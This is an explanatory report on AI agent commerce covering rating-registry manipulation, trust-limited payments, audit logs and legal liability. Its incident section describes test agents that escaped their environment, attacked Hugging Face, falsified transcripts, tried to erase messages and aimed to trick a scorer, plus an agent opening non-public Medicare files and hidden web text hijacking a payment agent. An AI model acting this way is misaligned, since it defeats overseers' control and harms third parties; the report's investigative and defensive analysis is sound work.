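The flag is an inference and doesn't prove that one party controlled the reviewers. The rule excludes funders that are contracts, but exchanges often pay customers from ordinary accounts, so it can group strangers who used the same exchange. Tracing funding back through several funders makes grouping strangers more likely. The percentage for BNB Smart Chain also represents only 45 reviewers.

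Behaviour is sometimes better evidence. On Base, one account used a contract to fund 80 reviewer addresses. Each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never made another transaction. Fifty-six followed the same sequence of eight transactions, ten ratings and then nothing. Eighty independent customers are unlikely to have done this. The flag ignores contracts as funders, so the researchers could have missed this group if they had not also examined how reviewers behaved.

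Another, more ambiguous group consists of twenty addresses with a common funder. They wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents on BNB Smart Chain, about three-quarters of all the ratings there. Nearly three in four of their scores were 70, which is an odd choice for someone trying to promote an agent. The addresses might belong to an automated testing service that uses several wallets, in which case the ratings would still count one opinion 20 times but wouldn't be fraudulent.

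Where an agent had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones typically raised its average score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. So flagged reviewers weren't always trying to boost the agents they rated. Some may have been attacking competitors or using a stricter scale.

### The price of a better score

Suppose the publisher's agent has four ratings that average 85, and the importer's agent buys only from sellers with an average of at least 90. If scores can't exceed 100, the publisher can calculate how many perfect ratings it has to add:

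k = ⌈n × (τ − m) ÷ (v − τ)⌉

Here n is the number of existing ratings, m their average, τ the threshold and v the highest possible score. The brackets mean rounding up. The publisher needs

k = ⌈4 × (90 − 85) ÷ (100 − 90)⌉ = ⌈2⌉ = 2

One more perfect rating would raise the average to 440 ÷ 5 = 88, and two would raise it to 540 ÷ 6 = 90. The median cost of submitting a rating on Base is $0.0027, so the publisher pays about half a cent for two. The publisher doesn't need two new addresses, because a reviewer can rate the same agent repeatedly, and one reviewer on Base did so 1,181 times.

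The registry doesn't cap ratings at 100, so a single rating of 110 would be enough to bring the average to 90 (450 ÷ 5). Sabotage is just as easy. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

Capping ratings makes manipulation more expensive as honest ratings accumulate. With 400 ratings averaging 85, the publisher would need 200 perfect ones to raise the average to 90, but at Base's prices these would cost only 54 cents. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median instead of the average, which stops a single extreme rating from deciding the result. However, if all four original ratings were 85, four perfect ratings would raise the median to 92.5 for about one cent. A better formula helps only if extra identities or ratings also become more expensive.

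The possible gain is small as well. Among agents on Base to which the study could attribute at least one payment, median receipts were $0.70, which is still 259 times the cost of one rating. The study didn't establish whether any buyer lost money because of a manipulated score.

### Deposits, receipts and limits

| Defence | What it requires | Cost to honest users | How one party can still pass as many |
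|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Money that a reviewer loses if a rating proves false | Less money available for other uses | It has enough money, or gets each deposit back and uses it again |
| Proof of a transaction | A payment to the agent being rated | Loss of privacy, and no ratings for free services | It pays itself |
| Limit per principal | Evidence of who controls each agent | Identity checks, or wrongful grouping with strangers | It uses nominees or separate sources of funds |
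| Personhood credential | A check that someone is a person who hasn't already enrolled | Enrolment, and exclusion of people who can't enrol | It buys or borrows other people's credentials |
| Trust-graph limit | A chain of existing trust between buyer and seller | Refused payments and extra fees | It can, but its new identities don't increase the total at risk |

If each reviewer had to deposit $10, running 1,000 reviewers at once would tie up $10,000. But if the registry returned the money after a day, the same $10 could support a new reviewer every day, which is Douceur's timing problem again. Keeping the deposit longer makes the attack costlier but also discourages honest customers from reviewing a $3 file. Somebody also has to decide which ratings are false, and that may be impossible when the complaint is a vague one about quality.

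Requiring a receipt would exclude reviewers who have never paid the agent, but it works less well against a seller that pays itself. Receipts can also be hard to match to agents. Among the ratings on Base, 669 included an x402 payment reference. Of those payments, 668 had gone to a single escrow contract that many agents share, so they didn't show which agent had earned the money.

Xiong and colleagues also propose limiting the influence of each principal rather than each address. A registry could group reviewers by verified identity or, failing that, by source of funds. Grouping by funds harms users only when it combines strangers who use the same wallet company and counts their two honest opinions as one. An attacker could avoid the grouping by funding each address through a different exchange account. It is harder to get many verified identities, but requiring them would end the open registration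 that attracted many users.

### Counting people

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person and has only one credential from the issuer. The issuer might check official documents, meet applicants in person or compare biometric data. In a privacy-preserving design, the holder can prove to the publisher that they have a credential without revealing their name. The publisher sees a pseudonym that stays the same on every visit, while other sites see different ones.

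If the publisher tied its free lookups to these pseudonyms, 200 agents under one person's credential would share 100 lookups a day. The publisher couldn't tell from the credential whether that person runs one agent or 200, because all of a person's agents share it. Moltbook could have required a credential from every owner and still had 88 agents per owner.

Several people can also act for one principal. A company with 50 employees might present 50 genuine credentials while pursuing a single interest. The three shipping quotes could come from agents registered to three different employees of the same carrier. For bids, the importer needs to know which companies are under common ownership, which proof of personhood doesn't show.

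Each issuer can also guarantee only its own limit of one credential per person. If the publisher accepted five issuers that didn't compare their lists, one person could appear as five. People can also sell the use of their credentials, as with other identity checks. Each new identity would still require another willing person, though, and cost far more than a new key.

### Limiting the loss instead

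A buyer that mainly wants to avoid being cheated may not need to know how many parties it faces. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system in which extra identities don't increase how much honest buyers can lose at one time.

The system records trust as links with dollar limits. Suppose the importer trusts the publisher up to $10, and the publisher trusts a weather service up to $10. The importer has never dealt with the weather service but wants to buy a $5 forecast from it:

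1. A program searches for a path of links from the importer to the weather service and finds the one through the publisher.
2. A contract checks that both links have at least $5 available. It pays the weather service and reserves $5 on each link, so that no other payment can use the same trust.
3. If the importer is satisfied, the contract frees both reservations and creates a direct link worth $5 from the importer to the weather service.
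4. If the importer is neutral or doesn't respond in time, the contract only frees the reservations.
5. If the importer complains, both links permanently lose $5. The importer doesn't get its money back.

Now suppose that the importer and a coffee roaster have each extended $10 of trust to a fraudster, and nobody else honest has. The fraudster can create 10,000 more identities and link them to one another with limits of $1,000 each. But every payment from an honest buyer still has to cross one of the two original links, so at most $20 is at risk. In the paper's notation, H is the set of honest agents, A the set of dishonest ones and c(e) the limit on link e:

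honest money at risk at one time ≤ Σ c(e), over all links e from H to A

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network derived from Ethereum payments between January and August 2026, with 1,055 participants and 1,628 links. Adding up to 10,000 Sybil identities didn't change the amount at risk under AgentValve. Under two simpler policies, which set spending limits by the number of good ratings or by the reported value of past sales, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities, reaching 10,000 times the original. The AgentValve result follows from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the software applies the rule correctly.

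The system is less certain to let enough honest payments through. Of 100 sample payments on the Ethereum network, 44 were impossible because there wasn't enough trust between the two parties. Even with fairly generous limits of ten links per path and eight paths per payment, the system allowed only 50. With the same limits on a denser artificial network of 8,192 participants, it allowed all 100. A new market would look more like the Ethereum network.

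Approving a payment over a single direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in Ethereum fees. At the same prices, the most complicated route in the tests would cost roughly $0.67 to $3.36, which could exceed the price of the coffee file. Both amounts are too high for a data request that costs a tenth of a cent.

Dishonest buyers can also damage the network by paying through honest parties and then complaining, which removes trust from every link on the path. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage by restricting path length. If a path can have at most L links, each dollar that dishonest buyers pay to honest sellers can destroy at most L − 1 dollars of trust between honest parties. In an artificial worst case with 16 links, each dollar paid destroyed the full $15. A buyer can do harm even without complaining, by repeatedly reserving links until the time limit expires.

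The $20 limit applies at any one moment, not to losses over time. A fraudster could sell the importer ten good files for $3 each, build up a direct link worth $30 from the ten positive responses, then charge $30 for a worthless file. If the importer didn't discover the problem before the deadline for complaints, the link would recover and the fraudster could repeat the fraud.

New sellers get their first link from a TrustRoot, a participant assumed to be honest. They pay a non-refundable fee equal to the trust they receive, so $100 of initial trust costs $100 whether one identity buys it or 100 identities share it. Somebody has to choose the TrustRoots when the system starts, which brings back a trusted authority, though one that doesn't need to identify every participant. The links would protect the importer's money, but the importer still couldn't tell from them whether its three shipping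 quotes came from the same carrier.

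## How is an action traced to its operator after something goes wrong?

An investigator looking into the importer's 400 unexplained purchases has to combine records from several companies, each with a stake in what she finds.

| Record | Keeper | What it can show | Keeper's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server log | Publisher | Which files the buyer requested, and when | Wants to keep the money |
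| Agent log | Importer | The agent's instructions, what it read and what it did | Would rather blame a thief than its own agent |
| Model log | AI company | The text it received and returned under the importer's account | Would rather blame the instructions than the model |
| Payment record | Blockchain, facilitator and custody company | The address that paid, and the credential behind each signature | The custody company wants its access rules to look sound |

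To join two logs, she needs a value that appears in both. The publisher's receipts contain transaction identifiers, so she can match them exactly to payments on the blockchain. If the AI company never received those identifiers, she has to match its log by account and time. She can't be sure which of the model's replies led to which purchase if the agent made five purchases a minute and the companies' clocks differ by 30 seconds.

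Gaps are harder to interpret than mismatches. Suppose 60 of the 400 purchases are missing from the importer's agent log. A thief may have used a copied credential from another machine, or the importer may have deleted the entries to make it look that way. If the AI company's log contains the agent's reasoning about those 60 purchases, theft becomes much less plausible.

Participants at the Institute for Security and Technology's workshop observed that current login and logging practices are based on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind every action. They suggested that investigators may have to work with probable attributions in complex cases with many agents. Two incidents in 2026, neither involving a payment, tested how well companies' records can identify an operator.

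### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered in July that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes more than 17,000 recorded events and attributes the whole attack to an autonomous agent system, but doesn't name an operator. The company didn't know which model the agents used, or whether the attacker had rented access to it or downloaded it. If the attacker had downloaded the model and run it privately, no AI company would have had logs for investigators to request.

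Hugging Face first sent the logs to commercial AI models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran a downloadable model on its own computers, and says this took hours for work that would usually take days.

The operator was OpenAI. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says it had been testing its models' cybersecurity skills and the agents got out of the test environment. On 27 June, before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents that were taking such a test and using an internal software server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

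On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later another internal alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, though nothing yet connected them to Hugging Face. The two companies' records came together on 20 July:

1. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files from an account at an outside company, where its agents had been storing material.
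2. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack.
3. Hugging Face reported that its own investigation had turned up the same outside account and the hostname of OpenAI's internal software server.

The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because the agents had found some of them on the public internet, where other attackers could have found them too. A hostname in an intruder's files could belong to another victim. But all three matches together are hard to explain by coincidence, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

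Identifying the operator took seven days from the end of the attack and four from Hugging Face's disclosure. It probably went quickly because OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider, and cooperated. An operator that wanted to hide could have deleted the files and said nothing.

Hugging Face later published a timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. Much of the evidence came from a machine that the agents had used as a base and that belonged to neither company. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this machine while stopping the attack, then matched them with its own logs.

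### What remained uncertain

The operator was known, but it was still unclear which agents had done what, and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined those questions over six days at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

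The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. To identify which agent wrote a message, they had to find the matching action in an agent's transcript. They tried this with a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity.

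About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells. The investigators couldn't rule out a small contribution from other models. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to estimate them. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. The falsifications the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could have missed subtler ones.

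Both companies initially believed the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. After studying the agents' recorded reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Hugging Face's logs could show which files the agents opened, but the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's records.

The investigation was only partly independent. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates in scope, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

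The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks outside investigators need, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved. At OpenAI, METR's team spoke with nine researchers in some depth but couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack.

OpenAI revised its public account too. On 21 July it described the research model as a "pre-release model", and a week later it said it had never intended to release the model. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post, argues that dated corrections are useful because they preserve what an organisation knew and what changed. An investigator would want a company's internal logs to preserve corrections in the same way.

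### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least 72 days after the agent opened the files and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI found out.

In this case, the operator reported its own agent. An ordinary access log at a government portal would record which files a visitor opened and the visitor's internet address. That address might lead only to a cloud company. The operator's logs can connect the visit to a particular agent and its task, but the government then depends on the operator for much of the explanation.

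If notice comes late, the other side may also have lost its evidence. For example, a portal that deletes its access logs after 60 days would have none left from June by 10 September, so it could not check the operator's list of opened files against its own records.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A company can make its log tamper-evident, so that others can detect later changes. Suppose the importer's log has four entries, e₁ to e₄, and H is a hash function. The importer hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until one value, called the root, is left:

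root = H(H(H(e₁), H(e₂)), H(H(e₃), H(e₄)))

If the importer sends the root to the publisher every hour, any later change to e₃ will produce a root that doesn't match the one the publisher has. The importer can also prove that e₃ is in the log without revealing the other entries, by supplying H(e₄) and the combined hash of e₁ and e₂. For a log of a million entries, such a proof needs only about 20 hashes.

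In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues looked for signs that agents had edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. They found attempts but no evidence that any had succeeded, though they could not rule it out. If OpenAI had regularly sent roots to an outside organisation, the investigators could have checked every message up to the last root for tampering.

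The importer could still leave out an entry, write a false one, or change one before sending the root. It could also send one root to the publisher and another to its insurer, and the two would notice only if they compared roots.

### Each party signs its own part

Audita, the audit system by Du and Chen, makes omissions harder by requiring every participant to sign its own messages. A message has five parts:

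m = (a, π, C, φ, σ)

Here a is the author, π the content, C the hashes of earlier messages the author acted on, φ the effect the author intends, and σ the author's signature on the other four. A recorder adds delivery receipts and seals the messages under a root that all parties hold.

The list of earlier messages commits each agent to an explanation for its actions. If the purchasing agent cites a seller's offer when it orders a payment, the importer can't easily claim that the agent was responding to something else. If somebody deletes the offer, the order still contains the offer's hash, so the gap is visible. Audita sorts messages by whether they pass every check, fail one, or are missing, and bases its findings on the ones that pass.

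A signed record shows that a party committed to an account of events, not that the account is true. An agent could sign the statement "I found this address on the publisher's website at 9.14" after inventing the address. The signature, the citations and the root would all be valid. An investigator would need evidence from elsewhere, such as the publisher's server log or an archived copy of the page.

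### One payment and three agents

When several agents contributed to a loss, even a complete and truthful record does not settle how to divide responsibility among their operators. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can emerge from interactions between agents that are outside any single organisation's control.

Suppose the importer wants a $600 annual subscription to the publisher's prices, and agents from three companies are involved:

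- A research firm's agent finds the publisher's payment address and sends it to the importer.
- The importer's purchasing agent orders the payment.
- The custody company's checking agent must hold any payment above $500 to a new address until a person confirms it.

A thief has replaced the address on the publisher's website. The research agent copies the false address, the purchasing agent orders the payment, and the checking agent fails to send a hold, so the thief receives $600.

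Tracing the payment is straightforward. The custody company's log shows that the purchasing agent's credential requested the signature, and the importer admits that it runs the agent. But that doesn't explain the loss, which required three things:

loss = false address sent AND payment ordered AND no hold

Audita starts from the loss and follows the citations back to every message that might have contributed. It discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of actions or omissions that would have prevented the loss if they had gone differently, and reruns the events to confirm the result. Each set receives a grade:

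ρ = 1 ÷ (|X\*| + |W\*|)

X\* is the set of actions or omissions that the test changes, and W\* is any set of other facts that the test must hold fixed. The vertical bars denote the number of items in each set. An agent's grade is the highest grade of any set that includes it.

In this case, changing any one of the three facts would have prevented the loss, so each agent gets a grade of 1 ÷ (1 + 0) = 1. The grades don't have to add up to 1 because they aren't shares of the blame.

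Now suppose there is no rule about holds, and the purchasing agent pays as soon as either of the other agents recommends an address. If both recommend the false one in time, Audita has to remove both recommendations to change the outcome, so each of those agents gets 1 ÷ (2 + 0) = ½. If the research agent's recommendation arrives only after the offer has expired, it has no effect, so that agent gets zero.

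| What happened | Research agent | Purchasing agent | Checking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checking agent failed to send a hold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both other agents recommended the false address in time | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Only the checking agent recommended it in time | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An agent can contribute to a loss without doing anything wrong, so Audita also examines what each agent's duties were and whether it met them. In the original case, the research agent copied the address accurately and the purchasing agent stayed within its instructions, so both contributed to the loss without breaching a duty. The checking agent, which belonged to the custody company, breached its duty to hold the payment. Tracing the payment, however, leads an investigator to the importer.

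The result depends on which duties the parties registered in advance. If the research firm had promised to confirm every address with a second source, its agent would have been in breach too. When Du and Chen kept the causes the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8 percent of cases. A court might apply a standard that differs from the registered duties.

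### Testing Audita

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language-model agents that solved school maths problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers, and a verifier. The researchers planted faults and ran three sets of 480 cases. They measured how far each method's assignment of responsibility was from the correct one, with zero meaning a perfect match.

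| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| A language model names one culprit | 0.589 |
| Remove one step at a time and see what changes | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which average each agent's contribution over different combinations | 0.223 |
| Audita, with access to the correct maths answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

A solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible for 138 of the 145 failures analysed, so a method that names only one responsible party would miss the other in those cases. Audita did slightly better than Shapley values, but on the smallest model tested it did worse, with an error of 0.111 against 0.041 for Shapley values.

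The second test simulated workplace accidents with robots, based on 42 public accident records. Audita assigned responsibility correctly in all 300 examples of each of the five accident types. It also assigned it to nobody in 300 accidents where nobody was at fault. Language models named a culprit every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE".

These scores warrant some caution because Du and Chen used their own definition of responsibility to determine the correct answers, which favors systems built on that definition. A perfect score mainly confirms that the software applies the definition correctly. It doesn't show that a judge or an insurer would divide responsibility the same way.

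The tampering tests are more informative for a dispute between companies. Forged messages had no effect on Audita because they failed the signature check. When the researchers removed the signatures and seals, the same forgeries shifted blame to an innocent party in all 450 trials. Deleting genuine messages made Audita's findings less precise, but its range of possible grades always included the right one, and it flagged every deletion.

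An insider with a valid key can also make an innocent agent a real cause of a loss. For example, a dishonest employee could program the purchasing agent to pay a thief only when the research agent sends a report, and to cite that report. Audita would then correctly identify the report as a cause of the loss. In 600 simulated attacks of this general kind, Audita always gave the innocent agent a causal grade of 1 but never classified it as culpable, because the agent had breached no duty of its own.

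Audita can't catch every wrong answer either. Du and Chen prove that if agents can make honest mistakes while following the rules, no test of conduct based only on the record can both clear every rule-following agent and catch every wrong output that caused harm. For example, the record shows no misconduct by the research agent that copied the false address, although its answer was wrong.

### What the method needs

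Audita assumes that keys are secure, that investigators can rerun the events exactly, and that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. Exact reruns require the same model, software and random settings. The importer rents its model, so the AI company would have to keep the old version available and make it respond identically each time. Otherwise investigators can only rerun the events many times and estimate whether removing a message reduces the risk of loss.

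Agents also don't always use the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31 percent of the coordination outside that channel, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility on its scale, though it didn't assign that responsibility to anyone else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had improvised their message board, and some also exchanged files through outside services.

Large incidents are also difficult to trace because each additional candidate cause doubles the computing work. Audita can handle about eight candidates in one second. Twenty would take roughly an hour, and 700 agents would be far too many unless the list were narrowed first.

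Most existing logs have neither signatures nor the information needed for a rerun, and the importer's investigator would probably have to start with logs like these. A reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent in 40.8 percent of 184 ordinary logs of failed agent tasks. Language models did so in 41.3 to 51.1 percent, depending on the prompting method.

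## Who is answerable in law?

A court can often decide which company is answerable for an agent's action even when nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted. An order placed by warehouse software binds the company that uses the software, although no employee intended that order. Under some payment rules, a customer has to pay for a transfer that a thief requested.

### Contracts that no person read

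The main American statute on contracts made by software is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which predates today's agents by about 25 years. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted it. New York relies on the federal E-SIGN Act and its own statute.

Suppose the publisher sues over the unpaid cocoa files, and the importer replies that its agent had permission to buy only coffee prices. Under section 14 of UETA, which Maine enacted as *Automated transaction*, two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The importer can't avoid the contract merely by showing that nobody saw the order, because the necessary intention comes from setting up the agent and using it.

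The publisher must also connect the order to the importer. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Attribution of electronic signature; effect* (Section 9) attributes an electronic record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person". An act of the importer's software counts as the importer's act. The publisher can prove that the order was the importer's act in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure works well.

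The term "electronic agent" is slightly misleading, because American agency law treats a program as a tool, not an agent. A court would ask whether a human buyer had authority to order the cocoa files, but with software it asks whether the importer was using the tool. The result is probably the same. If the buyer were human, the publisher would be protected by apparent authority, which binds a principal whose own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the buyer had permission. The coffee-only instruction was private, and the publisher had no reason to suspect it.

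If the engineer who left last year placed the order with old credentials, the order wasn't the importer's act. The signature is then only evidence, which the importer can rebut. A Maryland statute, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Determining attribution*, expressly puts the burden of proof on the party relying on the attribution, here the publisher.

UETA also lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with the other side's software, if the software gave no opportunity to correct it. This wouldn't help a procurement manager who bought the wrong price file by mistake and opened it, because a person who has benefited from a purchase loses the right to undo it, and the manager can't return what he has read. Mistakes by the importer's own agent come under the ordinary law of mistake.

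### The UN's model law

UETA's drafters had fairly predictable programs in mind. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024. The model law expressly covers systems that behave non-deterministically (UNCITRAL, 2025), but it has no legal force until a country enacts it.

Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing actions. A marketplace's rules, for example, might attribute every order signed with a member's registered key to that member. Without such an agreement, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". That person doesn't have to know about the individual action, and an unexpected result alone doesn't prevent attribution.

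According to the guide, a court should look for the person with the strongest link to the action. It can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, as well as the contract's purpose and usual trade practice. If a publisher sets the prices and receives the money, a sale by its agent would probably be attributed to the publisher, even if a hosting company runs the agent.

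Article 7 attributes an action to a person instead of to the machine, but UNCITRAL leaves open which of several people was operating the machine, so the article does not settle the dispute about the former engineer. The commission's 1996 model law on electronic commerce addresses that problem by letting the recipient, in some circumstances, rely on a message even after someone proves that an unauthorised person sent it.

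Attribution also doesn't decide who pays. An optional article 8 prevents the other side from relying on an action if two conditions are met:

- The party that used the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other side knew, or should have known, that this party did not expect it.

Buying one cocoa file wouldn't meet the second condition, because nothing about the order looked odd to the publisher. But suppose the importer's agent buys the same $3 file 400 times in an hour. The importer could hardly have expected that, and the publisher should have known that no customer wants 400 copies, so the publisher couldn't keep the $1,197 for the 399 extra copies.

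It is less clear whose knowledge counts if the publisher's agent handled all 400 sales and no employee looked. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a party's state of mind from how it designed and deployed the system, but left the question to judges. Singapore's highest court addressed it in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange had led trading programs to deal at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. The court examined what the programmer of B2C2's software had known when he wrote it, found that he had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake, and held Quoine in breach of contract. That reasoning is harder to apply to a language model than to software with fixed rules, because no programmer wrote the rule that produced a particular purchase.

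Businesses can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing on terms in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of such terms for the European Law Institute, which had not approved the May version.

### One payment under three sets of rules

A contract dispute is between buyer and seller. If the money has gone to a fraudster, the payer usually turns to its bank first, and different rules apply.

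Suppose an agent has permission to spend up to $500 per purchase. Text hidden on a website causes it to send $2,000 from a bank account to a fraudster, who delivers nothing. The agent uses its own valid credentials, and the bank notices nothing unusual.

If the account is a US business account belonging to the importer, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code applies. Under the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), a payment order can bind a customer "whether or not authorized" if the bank and the customer had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure. The bank must also prove that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any instruction from the customer limiting which orders it could accept.

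The bank therefore bears the loss if the importer sent it the $500 limit in time and the bank ignored the limit. If the limit existed only in the agent's instructions, the bank did nothing wrong by accepting the order. Since 3 June 2026, New York's wording has required a "record" showing the customer's instruction, and a signed electronic mandate might qualify.

The importer could also argue that the security procedure was not commercially reasonable. A court would consider the size, type and frequency of the importer's usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar customers use. A procedure designed for ten supplier payments a month may be unsuitable for an agent that makes hundreds. But the argument fails if the importer refused a reasonable procedure, chose a weaker one and expressly agreed to be bound by the orders that passed the weaker procedure.

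The importer can also avoid the loss under the New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*. Regardless of fault, the bank bears the loss if the customer proves that the order did not come from anyone "entrusted at any time" with the customer's payments, or from anyone who got into its payment systems or obtained security information from a source it controlled. The words "at any time" cover the former engineer, so the importer would bear the loss if he had sent the order. In the hijacked agent case, the importer could argue that the fraudster merely published some text and never had access to its systems. The bank would reply that the text reached those systems through the importer's own agent. The bank seems to have the better argument, and the importer has the burden of proof.

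If the $2,000 came from a US consumer's bank account, Regulation E applies. According to a law-firm alert on Mondaq, a consumer who gives an agent her credentials is presumed to have authorised its transfers, even those that go beyond what she intended, until she tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission. So as between her and the bank, she would probably bear the loss.

She would have a better chance with a credit card, which comes under Regulation Z. A card payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent that exceeded its limit arguably still had such authority, but she can separately dispute a purchase that never arrived. The card issuer would then credit her account and recover the money from the merchant's side. If the fraudster has disappeared, the loss would fall on the company that processed the fraudster's card payments.

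Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. If the payer denies having authorised a payment, article 72 requires the payment provider to prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly. A record that the payment instrument was used is not necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment. The provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day.

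The provider can make the payer bear the loss if it proves that the payer committed fraud or failed, intentionally or through gross negligence, to protect the credentials. The provider would probably argue that the payer consented in advance by connecting the agent, or that it was grossly negligent to give credentials to software that follows instructions in strangers' text. PSD2 doesn't specifically address either argument. Businesses also get less protection than consumers, because their contracts can exclude article 72.

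EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace most of these rules, but PSD2 still governs payments made in late 2026. The agreed text extends refunds to customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, which would not obviously help the owner of a hijacked agent.

| Payment | Deciding question | Who probably bears the $2,000 at first | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
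| US business account | Did the bank follow an agreed, reasonable procedure? | The importer | The bank had the $500 limit, or the breach came from outside the importer's side |
| US consumer bank account | Did the consumer give the agent her credentials? | The consumer | She had told the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments |
| US credit card | Did the agent have actual, implied or apparent authority, and did the goods arrive? | The merchant's side, because nothing arrived | The seller delivered what the agent ordered |
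| EU consumer account | Did the payer consent, and can the provider prove it? | The payment provider | Prior consent or gross negligence |

Article 4A covers instructions to banks, not the importer's usual USDC payments, so the importer's protection depends mainly on its contract with the custody company. In the EU, a dollar stablecoin such as USDC counts as electronic money, so payment law may apply when a company transfers it for a customer. In either case, the publisher can keep a settled x402 payment unless a court or a contract requires it to refund it.

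### User, deployer, wallet provider or developer

Whoever bears the loss at first may try to recover it from somebody else. The law-firm alert on Mondaq describes the rules between customers and banks as fairly clear, but not those between a user and the company that provides the agent. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every limit the user set but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. The outcome would depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

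The user is the obvious defendant for the other party to a contract. If the user is the principal, it usually can't avoid the contract by blaming its supplier, though it can sue the supplier afterwards. UNCITRAL's model law leaves such claims to national law.

The deployer, or operator, is sometimes a different company. A hosting company that openly sells on the publisher's behalf normally isn't a party to the sale. Under American agency law, however, a business that contracts for someone else without saying so is generally a party to the contract. An operator that hides its customers' names may therefore be liable for their purchases, which gives it a reason to identify them.

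A wallet provider's liability depends mostly on what it promised. If the custody company agreed to block payments above $500 and signed one for $2,000, the importer has a straightforward contract claim. If the company promised only to sign requests that carry valid credentials, and this one did, it did not breach the contract.

The developer of the model is usually the hardest party to sue for a lost payment. It often has no contract with the victim, and American courts generally don't allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Individuals can claim under them for injury, property damage and lost data, but not for a purely financial loss.

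Merchants can lose money without having done anything wrong, because a customer who dislikes what the agent chose has an incentive to claim that the purchase wasn't delivered as agreed. Large merchants can make the agent's provider accept this risk by contract, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power. Customers can still sue a provider that complies with card-network rules.

Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm or that they couldn't have foreseen it. Similarly, under Article 10 of the UN model law, using an automated system doesn't excuse a party from complying with the law.

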